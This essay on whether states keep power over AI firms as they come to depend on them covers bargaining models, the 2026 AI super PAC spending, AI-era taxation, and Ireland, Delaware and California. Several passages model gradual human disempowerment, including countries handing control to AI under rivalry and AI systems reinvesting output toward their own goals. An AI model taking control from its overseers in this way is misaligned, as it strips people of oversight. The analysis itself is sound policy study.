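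This gives governments a reason to use AI, but not necessarily a reason to let AI firms do as they please. A government could automate its whole army and still keep tight control of its suppliers, and one that feared invasion would have an unusually strong motive to make them obey. In wartime, governments have told factories what to make. Rivalry would weaken the state's control over the firms only if the measures that maintain that control also slowed the country down. Inspections, shutdowns and spare human staff might well do so, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

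A commenter argues that competition pushes companies to replace people with AI, using the example of two firms that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. The first pays $5,000 for a human and $5,000 for five AI workers, each of which can do a human's job. The second spends the full amount on AI, so it has ten workers to the first firm's six. The commenter expects investors to back the second firm, which can then cut its prices until the first goes bankrupt.

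A government could stop this at home by requiring every firm to employ the human, but foreign firms would be exempt unless their governments passed the same law. Mowshowitz expects rules that require human oversight to be expensive, hard to enforce and under extreme pressure from competition between countries. He also doubts the overseers would achieve much, because they would know they didn't understand the decisions and might lose their jobs if they delayed them by arguing.

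The commenter who defends the paper reduces the problem to two teams, each made up of humans and AI systems. Both teams start with the humans in charge, and every week each team decides whether to keep it that way. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in team B ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The team that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The commenter predicts that team A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in charge.

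The comment gives no growth rates, but it is easy to try some. Suppose both teams start with a strength of 1 and team A grows by 10 percent a week. If the condition costs team B 2 percentage points of growth every week, then after a year team A will be

(1.10 / 1.08)⁵² ≈ 2.6

times as strong. The author of the longer objection expects a different kind of cost. In that view, a team might have to stop once to get its AI systems properly aligned, but could then grow as fast as anyone. The table compares a permanent cost with a single four-week halt.

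| Cost to team B of keeping humans in charge | Team A after a year | Team B after a year | A's lead after one year | A's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% growth a week instead of 10% | 142 | 55 | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| No growth for four weeks, then 10% a week | 142 | 97 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

Team A pulls further and further ahead if team B is slowed permanently, even slightly, whereas a single delay leaves team B somewhat behind for good but doesn't widen the gap each year. Whether the slowdown would be permanent is probably the most important disagreement in the thread. It depends on whether an aligned system can be trusted to build aligned successors and to check them, which nobody knows yet. If it can, most of the delay happens only once. If people have to check AI systems forever because each new version might be misaligned, the slowdown is permanent.

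### Must the weaker side perish?

In the two-team model, team B dies because, under the model's rules, the weaker team dies. The longer objection is that both teams might survive. Team B is weaker than its rival, but it has 55 times its original strength, and most countries are weaker than a neighbour. Canada, for example, has long existed beside the United States, whose economy is many times larger.

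The same commenter works out what a winner-takes-all contest would mean for two AI companies. One of them is anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and it spends a month on safety work that its rival skips. It now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which is 2 months out of the 6-month range. If the safety work has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that the company wins with its AI under control is

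2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

compared with 1/2 if neither company had to worry about safety. The delay accounts for only half of that fall, because on its own it lowers the chance from 1/2 to 1/3. The risk that the safety work fails then lowers it from 1/3 to 1/6. Even so, a fall from 1/2 to 1/3 is a high price for one month. If the runner-up could carry on as a slightly smaller company, the delay would matter much less.

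Firms can fail from being slightly less efficient, because their customers leave. But a country whose neighbour's economy is growing faster keeps its territory unless somebody invades it or threatens it so effectively that it gives in. Whether a lead of 2.6 times would be enough for that depends on the weapons. A weaker country with nuclear missiles can deter a much stronger one, but perhaps not if the stronger one's AI could find and destroy the missiles before anyone launched them.

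The gap between the teams couldn't widen forever either. Growth of 10 percent a week would multiply team A's strength by about 58 billion in five years, and team A would run out of land and energy long before that. But this might not be much comfort to team B. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might live quite well while the machine economy was growing, but he expects the frightening phase to come later, when some basic resource becomes scarce again. A stronger country that had ignored its neighbour for years might then start to want the neighbour's land.

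Until that happened, team B's government could still give its AI firms an order and have them carry it out, even though team B would be weaker than its rival. That ability is what matters for the relation between a state and its AI firms, and team A would have given it up in order to win. The humans in team A therefore need a reason to hand over control, and the obvious one is fear that they will perish if they don't.

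The choice can be modeled as a small game. Suppose a president values the four possible outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better for her.

| | The other country keeps humans in charge | The other country hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps humans in charge | 3 | 0 |
| She hands over to AI | 2 | 1 |

She most wants both countries to keep humans in charge, an outcome worth 3 to her. Handing over while the other country holds back is worth 2, and both handing over is worth 1. She most fears being the only one to hold back, which she expects to end in conquest and which is worth 0. If she thinks the other country will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to her and handing over is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding back is better when p is above one half. Two countries that trust each other can therefore both keep humans in charge. Without that trust,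 both will hand over, although each would prefer that neither did.

Now suppose that the weaker country would survive, poorer but independent, and that it values this outcome at 1.5 instead of 0. Holding back is then better for it whatever the other country does, so it doesn't need an agreement. The premise that rivalry forces states to give up control is therefore much stronger if the weaker side doesn't survive than if it only falls behind.

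The numbers also depend on what leaders want. A president who would happily take the hundred years of wealth and power might value handing over alone at 4 instead of 2. If she also expected conquest when she held back alone, she would do better to hand over no matter what the other country did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. Davidson expects leaders to face this dilemma repeatedly. Each side could then punish the other for earlier cheating, which would make a stable agreement possible, but only if a country that is cheated once survives to the next round.

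AI might make such agreements easier to reach, but Duvenaud is unsure. He asks whether problems of this kind get easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together. His example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat as capable as any human. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to commit first to positions they couldn't abandon, and the states with less capable diplomats might refuse any complicated compromise for fear that it would ruin them later. A co-author adds, in a reply to Davidson, that there is usually no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating, so two sides can agree that a deal would help them both and still fail to make one.

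Duvenaud accepts that aligning AI systems with the people they serve might be enough. He thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is for countries to coordinate. If it is easy, things might be fine, but if it is hard, countries could end up disempowered even though they saw it coming. Part of the difficulty would be checking that the other side was keeping its word. Inspectors can count missiles, but to confirm that humans were still in charge of another country's army, they would have to find out whether its officers could overrule the AI systems and manage without them. A government would struggle to establish that even about its own army.

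## When dependence gives the other side power

The argument that a state loses power by living off AI firms assumes that whoever supplies its revenue has leverage over it. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a general rule for this in *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962). He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he held that it equals B's dependence on A:

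power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide, and less if B can easily get the same thing elsewhere. Someone who needs a loan to build a house depends on the bank, but less if three other banks would also lend. Similarly, a treasury that gets most of its revenue from AI firms depends on them less if it could raise the money elsewhere.

AI firms also depend on the state for courts, electricity and contracts, which gives the state power over them. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage. If a state and a firm depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but Emerson stressed that each may still control the other. A state and a firm that could ruin each other are as evenly matched as a pair that hardly deal with each other, but they have far more reason to avoid a quarrel.

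Emerson also listed four changes that would restore the balance, and a government at a disadvantage could try any of them. It could live on less money. It could find other sources, such as rival firms or an AI system of its own. It could make the firms want more of what it offers, from contracts to public honours. Or it could cut off their alternatives, for instance by persuading other governments not to take them in. He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less. A minister who stops valuing inspections may find it easier to give them up, but her government is just as exposed to the firms' next demand.

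### Splitting 100

A simple bargaining model shows how this might work. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. A state and an AI firm produce benefits worth 100 a year if they cooperate. If they fall out, the state gets only its fallback, s, and the firm gets only its fallback, f. Cooperation therefore creates a surplus of 100 − s − f. If they split the surplus equally, as in the standard solution by the mathematician John Nash, the state gets

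s + (100 − s − f)/2 = 50 + (s − f)/2

and the firm gets the rest.

| Situation | State's fallback | Firm's fallback | State gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm could move abroad, and the state has little other income | 10 | 40 | 35 | 65 |
| The same, but rival firms are ready to step in | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| The firm can't move, and the state has little other income | 10 | 5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
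| The state can't police the country without the firm | 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

A state with a fallback of 10 gets 35 if the firm can move and 52.5 if it can't. The state would do equally badly without the firm in both cases, so its dependence can't explain the difference. The outcome depends on how the state's fallback compares with the firm's.

The result fits Emerson's rule if dependence means how much of an even split each side would lose if they failed to agree. When the firm could move abroad, the state would lose 40 of its 50, while the firm would lose only 10. The firm therefore has an advantage of 30, and the state has to give up half of that, or 15, which leaves it with 35.

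In real bargaining, neither side knows the other's fallback exactly, and a government that will run out of money for its police in four weeks would probably settle for less than the formula gives it. Unlike an ordinary bargainer, a state also makes the laws on which the firm's fallback depends. If it can seize the firm's data centres before the firm moves, the firm's 40 might shrink to almost nothing. A state that can't police the country without the firm has lost the option of seizure as well as its income, which is why its position is so much worse than the others.

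In the model, depending on a sector is also different from depending on one firm. If five AI firms compete and the other four could replace any one of them, the state's fallback against each firm is 40. If all five merge, its fallback drops to 10 and its share falls from 50 to 35, even though the economy relies on AI as much as before and no tax law has changed. The same could happen without a merger if all five firms rented their models or data centres from a sixth.

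### When owners stop investing

Competing firms could still hurt the state without agreeing to, through the automatic punishment that Lindblom described. If a new tax makes the next data centre unprofitable, they will all stop building. Some political theorists concluded that no government can take much from the owners of capital, whichever party wins, because it needs them to invest.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein modeled this theory mathematically in a 1988 article, which reappeared in a later collection as *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski, 2010). They found that the theory is false once a policy is in force, because with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued investment. But the theory may be true before a policy takes effect. Owners who expect redistribution invest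 less while they wait for it.

An example with a 50 percent tax shows how both can be true. The tax applies to everything a firm takes in, but the firm can immediately deduct whatever it invests. If it spends 100 on servers, the deduction saves it 50 in tax on its other income, so the servers cost it 50. A year later they bring in 120, and the firm keeps 60 after tax. It earns 20 percent on its money, just as it would without the tax.

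If the tax will only start next year, the firm pays the full 100 for the servers now, because it has no taxable income to deduct them from. It would still keep only 60 of the 120, a loss of 40, so it will wait to invest. The government could prevent much of this delay by letting the firm deduct this year's investment from next year's income. The firm would then owe tax on only 20 and gain 10, which is still less than the 20 it would gain without the tax.

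This gives AI firms leverage over laws that parliament debates for years before they take effect. Their leverage comes mostly from what they haven't built yet. They have already paid for their existing data centres and will keep them running as long as the income covers electricity and other running costs. A firm also can't recover the cost of training a model by switching it off, so its threat is to cancel the next training run. A government content with its current AI systems could put up with that for some time, but one racing a rival country would find it much harder.

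The example leaves out other countries. The firm earns the same 20 percent at home and in a country without the tax, but at home the state has in effect paid for half the servers and takes half the gain. A firm with many equally good investments might not mind, but one that owns a single outstanding model would rather earn that model's profits in a country where it can keep them all.

### Wealth that can leave

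Owners who can move their wealth may gain a say in policy, which may be worth more to them than a low tax rate. In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (1985), the political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argue that a government in need of revenue may defer to taxpayers' views on policy so that they pay more willingly. Taxpayers with more mobile assets may gain more from this bargain. The rise of parliaments in Western Europe inspired their model, which they use to explain how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy.

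Imagine a king who collects 100 a year from landowners and 100 from merchants, and who starts a war that both groups oppose. The landowners can't move their fields, so they still pay 100. The merchants ship 40 percent of their goods abroad, so they pay only 60. If the king needs money for another war, he has good reason to consult the merchants before starting it, even if he never consults the landowners.

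An AI firm's most mobile asset is its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Two trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in under half an hour. Merchants needed weeks to move their goods abroad by ship. A firm that has replaced its staff with AI systems also doesn't have to persuade thousands of engineers to emigrate.

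If Bates and Lien are right, the owners of such models should be able to win concessions on inspections, liability and shutdown orders. The treasury might not notice anything wrong, because the firms would willingly pay their taxes in return. Revenue could reach record levels even as ministers dropped inspections. Ireland, Delaware and California already face milder versions of this choice between making concessions and risking revenue, because each collects a lot of money from companies or people who could leave.

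Weights are less mobile than they seem, however, because they are useless without chips. If most of the world's AI chips are in one country, a firm that moves its weights elsewhere may be unable to run them at the same scale. It may also lose its domestic customers if the government bars it from selling to them from abroad. The threat to leave is much more serious if several countries have spare data centres and would welcome the firm.

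A model that a firm copies abroad can also keep running at home, whereas once a merchant shipped his wool away, the king no longer had any of it. If a state made every AI firm deposit a copy of its weights, it could keep using a firm's model after the firm had left. This would improve the state's fallback, at least for a while. The state would need someone it trusted to run the model, and its copy would become outdated as the firm trained new ones.

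### Investment that has to stay

Data centres are more like the landowners' fields. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist who studied multinational companies, argued that a firm's bargaining position weakens after it has invested in something it can't take away. He called this the obsolescing bargain, and he had mainly mines and oilfields in mind.

Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, so a government that wants the mine has to offer generous terms. Once the company has spent its money and found the ore, it can't move the mine, and the risk that justified those terms has gone. The government then asks for a larger share. In the bargaining example, this corresponds to the firm's fallback falling from 40 to 5 after it has built, which raises the state's share from 35 to 52.5.

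A company that builds a data centre takes a similar risk. It can move the chips but not the building, the cooling or the grid connection, and finding and building another site with enough electricity could take years. Once the centre is built, the government can therefore raise the company's taxes or tighten the rules without much fear that the company will move it elsewhere.

But chips don't stay valuable for decades as ore does. A data centre will fall behind within a few years unless it gets new chips, so the firm regains bargaining power each time the government wants it to buy them. Companies can also plan ahead by insisting on long-term contracts before they build, or by spreading their data centres over several countries so that no government controls more than a fraction of them.

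Vernon's reasoning doesn't work for model weights, because a firm that has spent billions on training can't get the money back but can still take the weights elsewhere. A state that wants to benefit from the obsolescing bargain should therefore care a great deal about where the chips are. Chips are the part of an AI firm that the state's officers can find and switch off, and the weights need chips to run wherever the firm takes them.

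### Why SpaceX doesn't run a country

The American government depends on SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to launch astronauts and military satellites, and would struggle to replace it quickly. SpaceX also has a great deal of money and many excellent engineers. Yet it doesn't run a country, which suggests that dependence is not enough to give a company power over a state.

One answer is that SpaceX's rockets, engineers and money can't do everything a government does. Companies often become less efficient as they grow, and SpaceX can't make up the losses by taxing people, because it has no right to use force. It has to keep its costs down and do what customers will pay for. It also has to launch its rockets from some country's territory, where it relies on officials to close the airspace, courts to enforce its contracts and police to stop people from stealing its engines.

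An AI firm without any state would have the same problems. The fallback of 40 in the bargaining example is therefore what the firm would get under a different government, and with no government it would probably get far less. Much of a firm's leverage over its home state comes from other states willing to take it in. Those states could remove that leverage by agreeing on a common tax or by refusing to host firms that had fled an order. Such agreements are hard to keep, since each government would gain by making an exception for itself.

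AI might make a firm more self-sufficient than SpaceX. AI systems could do the work of engineers, managers and guards, and a firm might be able to add millions of copies without the confusion of hiring millions of people. It would then be less obvious that a company couldn't take on the functions of a government. But the firm would probably still have to buy minerals, rent factory space and pay contractors for the few jobs it couldn't do itself. It would also have to occupy land, which is hard to do without being subject to whoever governs it.

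Some people who think about AI risk doubt that a firm's need for courts and land would give the state any leverage, because they don't expect AI systems to obey tax codes once the systems can kill everyone who enforces them. This objection assumes that the systems have more force than the state. If they don't, the firm still needs some government's permission to operate.

### Leverage that firms buy

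Firms can also buy influence over a government through lobbying or campaign donations, but this differs from the leverage that comes from dependence. A government that can't pay its police without the AI firms is vulnerable whichever party is in office, and the firms don't have to spend anything to create that vulnerability. Campaign money works only if it changes who wins or what politicians are willing to do, and voters or rival donors can counter it.

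AI companies, their executives and their investors tried this on a large scale in the American congressional elections of November 2026. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry was divided. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Meta had its own super PAC, which aimed partly to counter state regulation of AI (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

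Leading the Future raised $80.8 million, according to federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million between them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Public First got most of its funding from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Critics cited there suggest that the company favours policies that would benefit it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts Anthropic's gifts to the Public First network's nonprofit arm at $40 million.

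*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donation on elections. Such a donation can still free up other money for campaigns, and the nonprofit is the largest donor listed in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), a record of the network's super PAC for Democrats.

Estimates of the total vary. Gage gives $72.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, counting only what they reported spending directly for or against candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own count, more than $63 million for Public First. Together these exceed Gage's total, probably because they include other costs.

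Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two were in uncalled races when NDTV Profit reported the results. Many of the winners were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. In the general election it entered three competitive races and lost all of them, according to Gage. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent about $5 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

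The two networks fought each other most fiercely in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his behalf, but Leading the Future gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes.

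Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed were elected. The Democrats among them won and the Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered more than the network's money. Two smaller groups opposed 11 candidates they considered too close to the industry, and all 11 lost. Gage advises caution about that record, because most of the 11 were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of the 41 local votes on data centres, which are better evidence of what people thought because voters weren't choosing between candidates from different parties.

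Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, but he came out in favour of the kind of state AI regulation its donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress will be much more frightened of voters than of pro-AI spending. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

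Election results can understate what the money achieved, because a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to propose a similar law. Blocking a federal law is also easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a network that wants Congress to do nothing needs far fewer allies than one that wants new rules.

Even with that allowance, the industry didn't get much for its money, which is some evidence that voters can resist a rich industry they dislike. It isn't evidence about the leverage that comes from dependence, because the federal government doesn't yet depend on AI firms for much of its revenue. Campaign money and dependence could reinforce each other. If AI firms used campaign money to get a merger approved, for example, the state would have fewer firms to turn to in a later dispute.

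In an AI-run economy, the owners of AI firms could also spend far more than they did in 2026, but even that might not be enough. Musk spent more than $445 million on that year's midterms, including $205 million on a failed attempt to win Ken Paxton a Senate seat in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

NDTV Profit reports that in 2026 Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. A firm whose work is done by AI systems would have hardly any employees to restrain political spending in this way.

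## Taxing and spending in an automated economy

A government that loses its wage taxes can tax profits, purchases or wealth instead, and the rates it would need are not very high. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of a country's output and the government taxes them at 30 percent, which raises 18 percent of output. If wages fall to 10 percent of output, the same tax raises 3 percent. The other 90 percent goes to the owners of machines, software and other capital, and a tax of about 17 percent on their income would replace the lost 15 percent of output.

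| Wages as a share of output | Revenue from a 30% tax on wages | Tax on capital income needed to reach 18% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% of output | none |
| 40% | 12% | 10% |
| 20% | 6% | 15% |
| 10% | 3% | 17% |
| 0% | nothing | 18% |

The tax rate on capital never has to go above 18 percent, which is less than the 21 percent US federal tax on company profits. But the example leaves out anything owners might do to avoid the tax, such as hiding income, investing less or moving abroad.

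Growth would make the problem easier. If AI made the economy six times as large, 3 percent of output would buy as much as 18 percent does now. But pensioners would probably expect a share of that growth, and the army would have to keep up with rivals whose economies had grown too.

### Which taxes still work

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek and Lockwood ask which taxes would do the least damage as AI takes over production. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, human work matters less and less, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption.

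Raising the tax on wages doesn't help for long. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of output that goes to capital and ε measures how much less people work when the tax goes up. If ε is 0.5 and wages are 60 percent of output, the maximum is 46 percent of output. When wages are 10 percent of output, it is 9.5 percent, and the government would have to take 95 percent of every paycheck to get it.

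Their first choice for a replacement is a tax on consumption, because it doesn't discourage saving. Suppose a woman has 100, which would double if she saved it until she retired. With a 25 percent sales tax, she can buy goods with a pre-tax price of 80 now or 160 later, so waiting still doubles what she gets. If the government instead takes 20 percent of the gain on her savings, she can buy goods worth 100 now or 180 later, so she has less reason to wait. This difference matters because an economy that runs on machines needs people to keep investing in them.

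A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth, because people pay the tax when they spend that wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a steady 25 percent tax on consumption is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 percent tax on existing wealth. They estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise all its tax revenue this way.

Taxing consumption has another advantage for a government worried about firms leaving, because a seller can owe the tax wherever the customer lives. But if the government pays a pensioner 100 and gets 20 back in sales tax, it has only recovered its own money. Once wages have gone, any new revenue has to come from people who live off capital, so a sales tax could come to depend on a small number of rich shoppers even though everyone pays it.

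Korinek and Lockwood also favour a tax on rents. A rent is income above the minimum that would persuade someone to do something. If a firm would build a data centre for an 8 percent return and actually earns 30 percent, the government could take much of the other 22 points and the firm would still build it. Land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopolies can all produce rents. Monopoly rents may matter a great deal if a few firms dominate AI.

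It is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten firms each spend $1 billion training a model. Nine fail, and the tenth takes in $11 billion. Its $10 billion profit looks like a huge rent, but the ten firms together have made only 10 percent on their money. If investors had expected a 90 percent tax on the winner's profit, they would have expected to get back only $2 billion of their $10 billion, and they would not have funded the models.

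In the second stage, a consumption tax can fail altogether. The owners of AI firms might already have everything they want and put all their profits into more data centres, or the AI systems might decide to reinvest the profits this way. If human consumption fell to 10 percent of output, a government that needed 18 percent of output would have to set the consumption tax at 180 percent. A tax on rents would still work, but it wouldn't apply to the ordinary return on capital, which by then could be most of the economy's income.

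Korinek and Lockwood therefore conclude that governments would have to tax AI systems' capital directly. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital. It spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest, and people live on the tax revenue. Whatever the government takes this year can't grow, so taxing more now leaves less to tax later. Under their simplest assumptions, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 percent a year. If the AI's capital would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year, a 4 percent tax would slow that to about 15 percent, and tax revenue would double every five years. Different assumptions about people's preferences raise the best rate to about 11 percent.

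In the model, the AI entity owns every machine in the country, yet it always pays its taxes and never hides capital or lobbies. The 4 percent is therefore an estimate of what a government should collect if it can. A state that had lost real power over AI systems might collect nothing.

Existing company taxes could be a starting point, but they let firms deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which roughly exempts the ordinary return on capital. Legislators would have to remove those deductions, preferably before AI firms became the treasury's main source of money.

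Governments could also buy shares in AI firms, for example through a sovereign wealth fund. Korinek and Lockwood favor this because the shares would pay most if wage tax revenue collapsed, and because owning shares doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on returns does. A government with enough shares could replace a firm's directors. But it would lose dividends whenever it ordered the firm to shut down a profitable system, so its finances would be at least as exposed as if it relied on taxing the firm.

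### Taxing the use of AI

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and AI firms already bill many customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that governments add a percentage to those bills. A 10 percent token tax would add 10 cents to a $1 bill, and the AI firm would pay it to the government of the country where the customer used the model. Smaller AI firms would be exempt. Sales to other businesses would also be exempt, following Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax only final consumption in the first stage.

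A firm couldn't avoid the token tax by moving its data centres to a tax haven, because its customers would stay where they were. The tax is therefore one of the few proposals that deal directly with firms' ability to leave. Countries without AI firms of their own could collect it too.

It is harder to know how many tokens a firm has sold. A model may generate a long chain of hidden reasoning before it gives a short answer, and only the firm sees all of it. The firm can also split the same text into tokens in different ways, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer is paying for. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company whose computers run the model to check the firm's figures, in up to three steps:

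1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it charges a standard amount for that type of model, based on average use. Norway does something similar with oil, which it taxes at an official price so that companies can't understate what they sold it for.
3. If that fails too, the AI firm has to let auditors see how its model generated the text.

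Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps are unsolved research problems. For now, auditors would need access to the model's internals, which is hard to require by law because of firms' intellectual property. When one company is both the cloud provider and the AI firm, the proposal would give it the same duties, so the taxpayer would in effect audit itself. A company could also download a free model and run it on its own chips, leaving no bill to tax. The suggested remedy is an international register of advanced chips.

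One objection to the tax itself is that it might persuade AI firms to set up elsewhere. Another is that it would keep prices up when cheaper AI could be spreading through the economy. Irwin and colleagues answer that governments could wait to phase in the tax until AI profits were very large. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries such as the EU could withstand retaliation better than a single country.

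Another objection is that governments should tax computation instead, because it is easier to measure. Irwin and colleagues reply that if a firm made its model twice as efficient, a tax on computation would fall by half even though the model still replaced as much human work. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall by half if competition forced the firm to pass the saving on to customers.

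The bigger problem is that a token tax with an exemption for businesses would raise very little. In an AI-run economy, most AI use would take place inside companies or between them. If households spent 3 percent of output directly on AI services, a 10 percent token tax would raise 0.3 percent of output, while the government in the opening example needs 18 percent. Taxes on automation are also usually meant to give companies less reason to replace workers with AI, and the exemption would leave that reason unchanged. Removing the exemption would raise more but discourage investment. A token tax couldn't fund a state, but it could be a useful addition to a sales tax.

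### Ireland and its multinationals

Any of these taxes could leave a government relying on a small number of payers, as Ireland already does. Corporation tax makes up a quarter of Ireland's tax revenue, and large American multinationals pay three quarters of that, according to the Irish Examiner's *Changes could leave Ireland 'even more reliant' on corporation tax*. In *More concentration, more risk*, a note for Ireland's budget watchdog (the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council), Cronin (2026) estimates that three corporate groups paid 46 percent of all corporation tax in 2024, which would be more than a tenth of the state's tax revenue.

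The council doesn't name the three, but company accounts point to Apple, which paid about €5.8 billion, Microsoft (about €4.8 billion) and the drug maker Eli Lilly (about €2.2 billion), according to The Irish Times' *Three multinational companies paid close to 50% of State’s corporate tax* (2026). Microsoft employs about 6,400 people in Ireland, so it paid roughly €750,000 in corporation tax per employee, which is already quite close to a tax base without workers.

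Losing this money would hurt Ireland's public finances. The government estimates that the domestic economy doesn't account for €18.8 billion of corporation tax in 2026, and without that money the budget would be almost €11 billion in deficit, according to The Journal's *It wouldn’t take much to wobble the country’s finances right now*. The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026) reports that the government also plans to spend 90 percent of the corporation tax it collects between 2028 and 2030, so it is saving little to fall back on.

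The Apple tax case is the clearest sign that Ireland gave way to a company. In 2016 the European Commission ruled that Irish tax arrangements had given Apple an illegal subsidy, and it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion. Apple appealed, and so did the Irish government, which argued that it had given the company no special treatment. The government was trying to avoid collecting a sum equal to nearly two years of corporation tax. The EU's highest court ruled against Ireland and Apple in 2024, and Ireland collected about €14 billion, including interest.

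The ease with which multinationals can leave explains why Ireland sided with Apple in 2016 better than Ireland's dependence on them does. Multinationals can move profits between subsidiaries without closing a factory, and Ireland had attracted them by promising low taxes that wouldn't change unexpectedly. Willingly enforcing the order to collect back taxes from Apple would have made that promise less believable to other companies it hoped to attract. Corporation tax brought in about €7 billion in 2016, a quarter of what it brought in by 2024, so Ireland depended on such companies much less then than it does now.

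Ireland's later behaviour supports this explanation. In 2021 most governments agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for large multinationals. Ireland held out for a few months before joining. It now charges companies with revenue above €750 million an effective rate of at least 15 percent, up from 12.5 percent. The finance ministry expects the change to bring in about €2 billion in 2026, €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year after that, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

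Ireland raised taxes on its largest companies when it depended on them more than ever. It could do this because the companies had fewer places to go for a lower rate. Irish ministers acted under pressure from other governments, which together had a power over multinationals that Ireland lacked on its own. Cronin warns that changes in American tax or trade policy could still affect where the companies locate.

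### Delaware and its registered companies

Delaware has about a million residents and roughly twice as many registered companies. Most of these companies do no business in the state and register there for its corporate law and specialist court. Their annual franchise tax and related fees provide roughly a quarter to a third of the state's general revenue.

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion that Tesla had awarded Elon Musk. Musk told other companies to leave the state, and in June Tesla's shareholders voted to move its registration to Texas. By early 2025, newspapers reported that Meta might leave too. Delaware's legislature responded with a bill that became law in March 2025, about five weeks after it was introduced. The law made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling owner, and it limited which internal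 documents they could demand to see.

Delaware had depended on company registrations for decades, yet its judges had often ruled against powerful owners. It gave way quickly once well-known companies began to leave and Texas and Nevada were competing for them. A company can change its registration with a shareholder vote and some paperwork, without moving any employees.

No single company had much leverage over the budget, because even the largest pay at most $250,000 a year in franchise tax, but legislators feared that hundreds of others would follow Tesla. They cared so much because the state depended on revenue from registrations. A state that got 1 percent of its revenue that way could have let the companies go. Musk's anger at one court ruling became a threat to the budget because companies could leave so easily.

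### California and its billionaires

California depends more on taxing the income of people who got rich in industries such as technology than on taxing companies. The top 1 percent of its taxpayers usually pay 40 percent or more of its income tax. In November 2026 its voters considered Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that 52 percent voted against it. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators can't overturn the ban, but another popular vote could.

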